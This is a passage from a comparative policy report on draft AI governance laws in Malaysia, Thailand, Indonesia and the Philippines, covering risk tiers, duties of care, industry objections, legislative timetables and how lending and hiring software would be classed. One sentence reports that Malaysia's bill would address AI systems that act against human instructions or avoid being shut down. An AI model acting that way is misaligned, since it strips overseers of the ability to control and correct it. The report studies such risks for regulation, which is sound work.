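The deputy digital minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, told parliament in January 2026 that the bill would create a statutory "duty of care" for those who develop and implement AI, according to Malay Mail's *Deputy minister* (2026). The July paper instead requires developers and deployers to have "due regard" for five principles: human dignity, transparency and explainability, accountability, safety and security, and responsible data governance. They must actively apply these principles in proportion to the system's nature, context and potential impact.

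A duty of care, in the usual legal sense, requires people to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances, and a court often decides only after something has gone wrong. A list like Annex III of the EU AI Act settles more in advance, because a company that makes hiring software for the EU market can look up recruitment and find out which duties apply. Under a general duty, the company must work out for itself which harms are foreseeable and how much testing is enough.

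A general duty leaves fewer gaps than a list. It can cover a product nobody had thought of when the law was written, whereas a list needs an amendment. Vietnam's list covers software that assigns boarding gates but not software that rejects job applicants. A general duty would at least require the makers of both to think about harm.

"Due regard" may be weaker than a duty of care. It requires companies to apply principles, but a company could do so conscientiously and still cause harm that reasonable care would have prevented. It is also unclear whether a victim could sue for a breach. Wilson said existing laws would deal with the negative effects of AI, which suggests the bill would not create a new right to compensation.

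Since July, Gobind has described more specific rules. Developers of chatbots for children would have to build in content filters and assess risks regularly, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026). In October he said the bill would also address AI systems that act against human instructions or avoid being shut down, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* ("AI Governance Bill tackles risks of autonomy and identity misuse"). The final bill may therefore combine a general duty with rules for particular products.

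### Anwar's claim about Western practice

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 24 February 2026 that the bill would give special attention to citizens' rights and to moral and ethical questions. The Sun Daily's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability* (2026) quotes him saying this "may differ from Western practices", which he thought focused on technical and legal matters.

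The paper supports him in one respect. Its five principles, which include respect for human dignity, would bind the developers and deployers of every system within the bill's scope, including low-risk ones. The EU Act has no general duty to respect human dignity and mostly leaves low-risk systems to voluntary codes.

Otherwise the contrast is hard to find. The EU bans social scoring and the exploitation of vulnerable people for moral reasons, and requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. Two of the four categories in Malaysia's own definition of harm depend on the constitution and on written law. Anwar was answering a question about copyright, and the EU already requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy.

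When an MP asked about classifying risks as the EU does, Anwar also confirmed that the law would include a risk classification framework. MyDIGITAL's *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill*, the tender for help with drafting, had already asked for advice on risk-based regulation and for "international comparative analysis". The bill differs from the EU model mainly in defining its risk tiers by intent and harm instead of listing uses.

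### The loan software and the hiring software in Thailand and Malaysia

Neither product is likely to be high-risk in Thailand, because Section 35 does not mention finance or employment. The 2025 principles would have let a financial regulator put loan software on its own list. Under the 2026 draft, a decree could still require a licence for either product. Either product would be illegal if it discriminated on a broad scale by using irrelevant data, for example if a lender's software marked down everyone with certain surnames.

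The bank's software supplier might also have to accept compulsory contract terms and process data in Thailand. The draft could therefore place tighter rules on where the loan software runs than on how it treats applicants. Tilleke & Gibbins' summary of the draft does not include the right to an explanation that ETDA considered in 2025.

In Malaysia the hiring software would probably be high-risk. *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026), by the consultancy Access Partnership, reports that the consultation paper gives employment as an example, along with clinical care, welfare decisions and critical infrastructure. The consultation paper does not explain which of the four harms an unfairly rejected job applicant suffers.

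The loan software is harder to classify. Refusing someone a loan does not kill, injure or imprison them, so the software would most likely be high-risk only if it might break a written law. But almost any software that handles personal data might break the data protection act, so the classification depends on how likely a breach has to be. Even if the authority treated the software as low-risk, the principle of human dignity would count against making important decisions entirely without human review. A bank that rejected applicants automatically would probably need to let them appeal to a person.

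### Objections, replies and timetable

BSA objected to the open-ended categories in both proposals. It told Malaysia that the category of "any written law" could put a breach of the rules on buying office supplies on the same level as a breach of a law that prevents injuries (BSA, 2026). It asked both governments for a closed list of high-risk uses, such as decisions on jobs and credit. The loan software and the hiring software would be on such a list, so on this point the industry's proposal is stricter than the Thai draft. But BSA also wants both governments to drop the prohibited category, and Thailand to drop strict liability and data localisation.

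BSA argues that strict liability would deter investment and that Thai civil law already compensates victims when someone is at fault. But a patient or borrower may be unable to prove fault in software they cannot examine. BSA has a stronger case on timing, where it asks for 12 to 18 months from the publication of the detailed rules. Thailand's main duties would start 180 days after the law is published, possibly before any decree sets out which systems are high-risk. Vietnam's law took effect four months before its list of high-risk systems appeared, and the EU had to postpone its high-risk duties because standards were late.

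In Malaysia, BSA warned that companies might have to report the same event to several authorities, and criticised the lack of thresholds and deadlines for reports. The paper had already included a commitment to integrate existing reporting systems. Gobind repeated this commitment in parliament on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026), and said the aim was to avoid overlapping functions. Integrating the systems addresses the complaint about duplication, but not the one about how many minor events companies would have to report.

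*Leading Regional AI Governance* (2025), by the Malaysian civil society group Sinar Project, called for an independent safety body, a public register of AI systems and a way to track complaints eight months before the consultation paper was published. The consultation paper's central authority and complaints channel partly meet these demands. However, the law firms' summaries do not mention a register of AI systems or say whether the authority would be independent of the government.

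The Thai draft had made no visible progress by December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Prohibition of goods and services in Principles of Artificial Intelligence Act* records no step after the consultation ended on 14 August, and there is no sign of a revised text or a public reply to BSA. ETDA must still consult other agencies before the responsible ministry asks the Cabinet for approval in principle. Rajah & Tann Asia expected the law to take six to 24 months to pass and come into force.

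Malaysia's bill has been delayed repeatedly. In November 2025, Gobind said that drafting was in its final phase, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill imminent* (2025), but the July 2026 paper was published before formal drafting had begun. Access Partnership then expected the bill to reach parliament in November or December 2026. In September, Gobind gave the first quarter of 2027 as the latest date, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). By October, he expected to table it in early 2027, as The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported. BSA has asked for another consultation on the bill's text before it is tabled.

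## Indonesia and the Philippines: a presidential regulation and competing bills

Indonesia's government has drafted two presidential regulations on AI, which do not need a vote in parliament. In the Philippines, members of Congress have filed dozens of AI bills, and a House working group has merged 26 of them into one. There is no sign that either country had finalized its rules by early December 2026.

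### Indonesia's path from a circular to a regulation

Indonesia's communications ministry issued a non-binding circular on AI ethics in December 2023, setting out values for companies and public bodies. In 2025 the ministry consulted the public on a white paper for a national AI roadmap and on a draft ethics guideline. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, of the law firm Anggraeni and Partners, report that 443 people from government, universities and industry were involved.

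Those two documents became two draft presidential regulations. The one on the roadmap, which runs from 2026 to 2029, is mostly industrial policy. It would create a "Sovereign AI Fund", fast-track projects such as tuberculosis screening and food price forecasts, and a task force under the communications minister to coordinate ministries. *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* (Widianto, 2026) reported that the government also wanted AI in the president's priority programmes, including a $15 billion free-meal scheme. According to *Consolidation Without Completion* (Noer and Putra, 2026), AI would design menus, monitor hygiene and help determine which poor households receive cash transfers. A mistake in choosing those households could leave a family without income, so the government would be using AI for the kind of decision that its other draft, on ethics, treats as high-risk.

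### What a presidential regulation can do

Indonesia's president can issue a presidential regulation without parliament, which should be quicker than passing a statute. But the regulation ranks below statutes and cannot contradict them. A presidential regulation on AI also could not impose prison terms or criminal fines, because the country's 2011 law on lawmaking allows criminal penalties only in statutes and regional regulations.

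Administrative sanctions are less clear-cut, but there is a precedent in a 2021 presidential regulation that let authorities fine people who refused a COVID-19 vaccination, or withhold their social aid. The lack of fines in the ethics draft therefore looks at least partly deliberate.

### The ethics draft of January 2026

The ethics draft is dated 27 January 2026. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq explains that it covers the government, AI users and "AI business actors", a group that includes developers, system providers, operators and companies that supply data. It has three risk categories:

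- Unacceptable risk covers uses that threaten users' safety and human rights. The examples are live face recognition in public without a legal basis, and social scoring that decides who gets access to services.
- High risk covers any AI that uses "specific personal data", such as health, biometric, financial or children's data. It also covers AI that may significantly affect areas such as employment, education, law enforcement or access to finance.
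- Low risk covers AI with little or no threat to rights or safety, such as a chatbot that gives out office hours.

Indonesia's high-risk category is much wider than the EU's. A budgeting app that sorts a user's purchases would be high-risk in Indonesia because it uses personal financial data, but the EU's Annex III does not list such apps.

Classifying a system as high-risk would change little, however. Companies would assess their own systems for problems such as bias and privacy risks. Ministries would receive complaints about ethics violations and could forward them to the company concerned. Ministries would also report regularly on AI in their sectors. A national monitoring system would support this work, but the draft gives no technical details. Ministries, institutions and "sector actors" would have two years to prepare. The monitoring rules exempt non-commercial research and sensitive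 defence and security uses.

The Indonesian draft has risk categories like the EU's, but there is little sign that each one carries separate duties. Mondaq recommends bias tests, audit trails and human oversight for high-risk systems as good governance, without citing an article that requires them. It describes no licences, outside checks or full sanctions regime, and no penalty attached to the "unacceptable" category. It also mentions no rule on labelling AI-made content and no duties for general-purpose models.

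Noer and Putra think the draft's risk classification is modelled on the EU AI Act, but that its reliance on self-assessment and voluntary compliance is closer to ASEAN's approach. They defend the combination because a strict regime could be unenforceable. Indonesian regulators are still learning how to oversee AI, and much of the country's AI comes from foreign companies that are hard to reach under Indonesian law.

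This is a good reason not to require conformity assessments that nobody is equipped to carry out, but a weaker one for leaving social scoring unpunished, because a regulator does not need testing laboratories to find out that a city is using citizens' scores to ration public services.

### An unsigned regulation and a trade agreement

Noer and Putra attribute the delay to consultations and slow coordination between ministries, some of which already regulate areas the drafts would cover. In June 2026, the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said AI-specific rules were urgent, according to ANTARA News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026). On 17 July the government was still preparing both the roadmap and the ethics rules, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* ("Government prepares presidential regulation and AI ethics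 rules", 2026). Noer and Putra expected both regulations by the end of the year if there were no further delays.

There is no sign that President Prabowo Subianto had signed either by the end of October. The deputy minister, Nezar Patria, was still calling for robust risk mitigation that month, according to ANTARA News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026).

Signing the presidential regulation might not be enough. The Jakarta Post editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argued in September that executive orders and decrees alone were "fundamentally insufficient" for such a consequential technology. Criminal penalties, at least, would need a statute. Noer and Putra worry instead that the drafts date from 2025 and do not address AI agents. They suggest reviewing the rules every two or three years.

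Indonesia's trade agreement with the United States, dated 19 February 2026, could also affect its options for regulating AI. Under the framework for that agreement, announced in July 2025, Indonesia committed to give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data to the United States. The framework did not mention AI rules. Its terms would make it harder for Indonesia to require local data processing, as Thailand's draft would for some services, but would not prevent it from adding high-risk duties or fines.

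### Three Philippine bills

The Philippines already has some guidance on AI. Morrison Foerster lists an advisory from the National Privacy Commission on how the data protection law applies to AI, and non-binding principles from the central bank for the institutions it supervises. The education department has issued guidelines for schools, according to *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, an article on the Inquirer's website.

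Many bills in Congress propose something stronger. Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026) counted about 40 House bills and seven Senate bills in June. Three of them show how widely the proposals differ, especially on who should regulate AI.

Senator Pia Cayetano filed Senate Bill 25 in July 2025. It would set up a National AI Commission under the science department, with the power to decide cases and impose administrative sanctions. The bill would make it illegal to develop or deploy an unregistered AI system, whereas the EU AI Act requires registration mainly for high-risk systems. It has three risk tiers and expressly covers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. The EU AI Act has no such category.

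In the Philippines, *House Bill No. 13*, by Ferdinand Martin Romualdez and two colleagues, would create a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence. MEXC's *What is the proposed Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), a repost of a Rappler article, explains that the council would advise the government and include an ethicist, a psychologist and a human rights advocate as well as technical experts. A separate AI Board would investigate violations and issue fines. Unlike the EU AI Act, House Bill 13 and similar House bills would also give separation pay and unemployment benefits to workers who lose their jobs to AI, and require the labour department to help them find new ones.

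The third proposal, *HB 00057* in the Philippine House of Representatives, is a "National Artificial Intelligence Code". A Bureau of Artificial Intelligence Systems in the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) would regulate public and private AI. The code combines an AI bill of rights with registration, audits, risk classes and banned practices.

### The merged House bill

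By December 2026 the leading text was a substitute bill, the Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act. Representative Javier Miguel Benitez, who chairs the House working group on AI, presented it to business leaders on 30 June. It merges 26 bills, three resolutions and a speech, according to The Manila Times (2026). The bill would create a Philippine AI Commission under DICT, which would start in phases and could not use its powers until it met specified readiness requirements. This should help prevent a last-minute postponement like the EU's, although a slow start at the Commission could still delay enforcement.

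*Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026), an article on Philstar.com, reported that the bill has more provisions on building AI, including funds for researchers' access to computing power, than on restricting it.

*Shaping the Blueprint*, a University of the Philippines policy brief (Florano, Marfil and colleagues, 2026), gives the fullest account of the bill's rules. The bill has four tiers: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk. The Manila Times reported that the bill's bans include AI-generated abuse imagery and AI-enabled vote manipulation.

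Congress would write the main high-risk areas into the law itself, as the EU did. The bill presumes systems to be high-risk in eight areas: biometrics, employment, financial services, education, social welfare, elections, disaster warning and healthcare. Most of these overlap with Annex III of the EU AI Act. Disaster warning is a sensible local addition in a country with frequent typhoons and earthquakes. The list leaves out law enforcement and migration, which are both in Annex III.

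High-risk systems would need full registration and a conformity assessment. Limited-risk systems would need only a light notification, and minimal-risk systems would need none of these. Unlike Indonesia's categories, these tiers determine what a system's operator has to do. Florano and colleagues do not specify whether companies could carry out the assessment themselves, which would greatly affect the cost.

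The bill also gives everyone the right to know that an automated decision was made about them, receive an explanation a layperson can understand, contest the decision and have a human review it. The brief mentions no duties for general-purpose models and no rule on marking AI-made images or text, although the bill does penalise "deceptive use of AI".

Fines range from 100,000 to 10 million pesos (roughly €150,000 at most), a small sum for a large bank. A more serious threat is prison terms of six months to 12 years, which the EU AI Act does not include. The longest terms are for using AI to commit or conceal fraud and other crimes, or to cause harm. Companies that can document that they followed recognised standards would have some protection.

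### What the forum in May found

The policy brief draws on a forum that the university held on 26 May 2026, with 120 people online and 18 in the room. The organisers polled the audience on 14 questions about the planned law. The results included:

| Question | Most popular answer | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| One framework law or separate laws for each sector? | Framework law | 40 of 49 |
| Should the law define a right to explanation? | Yes | 30 of 35 |
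| Two risk tiers or four? | Four | 15 of 29 |
| Should prison be a possible penalty? | Yes | 24 of 26 |
| Should penalties vary with size, severity and harm? | Yes | 18 of 23 |
| Who should bear the burden of compliance? | Both developers and deployers | 8 of 11 |

Florano and colleagues conclude that the bill largely matches what stakeholders want, but the poll is weak evidence for that. No question drew more than 49 answers, and people who attend a forum on AI legislation probably favor such legislation more than most businesses or voters do. A bare majority of 29 people supported four tiers, the feature closest to the EU Act.

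The brief also misreports one of its own results. It recommends reconsidering the Commission's place under DICT because more participants preferred the science department, but that result comes from the question about funding. On where to place the regulator, DICT led the science department by 39% to 35%, according to UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives*, a difference of one vote among the 23 people who answered.

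### Should rules follow the actor or the function?

In *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, Ferrer and Tupaz (2026) argue that Congress is copying a law meant for a different economy. They find that most of the House bills borrow the EU's risk classes, conformity assessments, provider duties and rules for general-purpose models, including computing thresholds. The EU has companies such as Mistral that develop advanced models, and the market power to make foreign developers comply. The Philippines mostly uses AI that others have built, so they think many of these duties would have no practical effect there.

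Ferrer and Tupaz also object to sorting companies into providers and deployers. Their example is a Philippine lending platform that builds its own credit-scoring model, supplies it to partner banks and uses it on its own borrowers. The platform is both a provider and a deployer, and the bills lack the EU's rules for companies that change roles. Ferrer and Tupaz would instead base duties on the functions a company performs and the harms they can cause. The platform would have to disclose that it scores borrowers, undergo audits when it supplies the model to a bank, and explain its decision when it refuses a loan. Existing regulators would enforce these duties in their own fields, with the central bank covering credit and the labour department covering software that manages workers.

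Benitez told the summit that his team had compared foreign frameworks without copying them and had built the bill on existing Philippine institutions. "We should not stifle innovation, but we regulate the risk," he said. He also invited companies and experts to challenge the text before the working group met again in July, Bayoran reported in *Benitez pushes balanced AI regulation*. Cayetano similarly says her Senate bill seeks "a careful balance", according to ABS-CBN's *Pia Cayetano files bill to regulate AI, create 'National AI Commission'*.

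The merged bill's four tiers and conformity assessments strongly suggest EU influence. But the bill addresses part of the objection by dividing responsibility among all operators according to their role in the supply chain, and by granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions regardless of who makes them. The lending platform would have to give a rejected borrower an explanation whether it counted as a provider or a deployer. Ferrer and Tupaz have a stronger point about existing regulators. The Commission would have to consult those regulators when it writes the detailed rules, but it would still be a new central body that needs staff who understand lending, hiring and medicine.

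### A missed date and an executive order

In February 2026, Benitez's timetable called for the House to pass an AI law by July, according to Watchmen Daily Journal's *Solon pushes legislative plan to accelerate AI adoption* (2026). But the working group only held its second meeting on the merged bill on 13 July, and there is no sign of a later step in the House. The Senate would also have to agree, and its main bill puts the regulator under a different department. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in mid-2028 will lapse.

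President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. acted before Congress, signing Executive Order 131 on 12 November. The order adopts a national AI governance framework, which includes a "risk-based policy toolkit", and creates a National AI Council that reports to him, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026). Ferrer and Tupaz had suggested in June that an executive order could get agencies working together before any law passed. But the order cannot create new crimes, so the prison terms in the merged bill still depend on Congress.

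### The loan software and the hiring software in Indonesia and the Philippines

Both products would be high-risk in both countries. In Indonesia, the loan software would qualify on two grounds, because it uses personal financial data and affects access to finance. The hiring software would qualify because it affects employment. In the Philippines, the merged bill presumes that AI used in financial services or employment is high-risk.

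The consequences would be very different. An Indonesian bank would assess its own loan software, and a rejected borrower could complain to a ministry, which might pass the complaint on to the bank. Indonesia's 2022 data protection law would help the borrower more. It already lets people object to significant decisions made solely by automated processing, and it allows fines of up to 2% of annual revenue for some violations.

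A Philippine bank would have to register the software and put it through a conformity assessment. A borrower who was refused a loan could demand an explanation and have a person review the decision. Job applicants rejected by hiring software would have the same rights, which they would not have under Vietnam's list of high-risk systems or the Thai draft.
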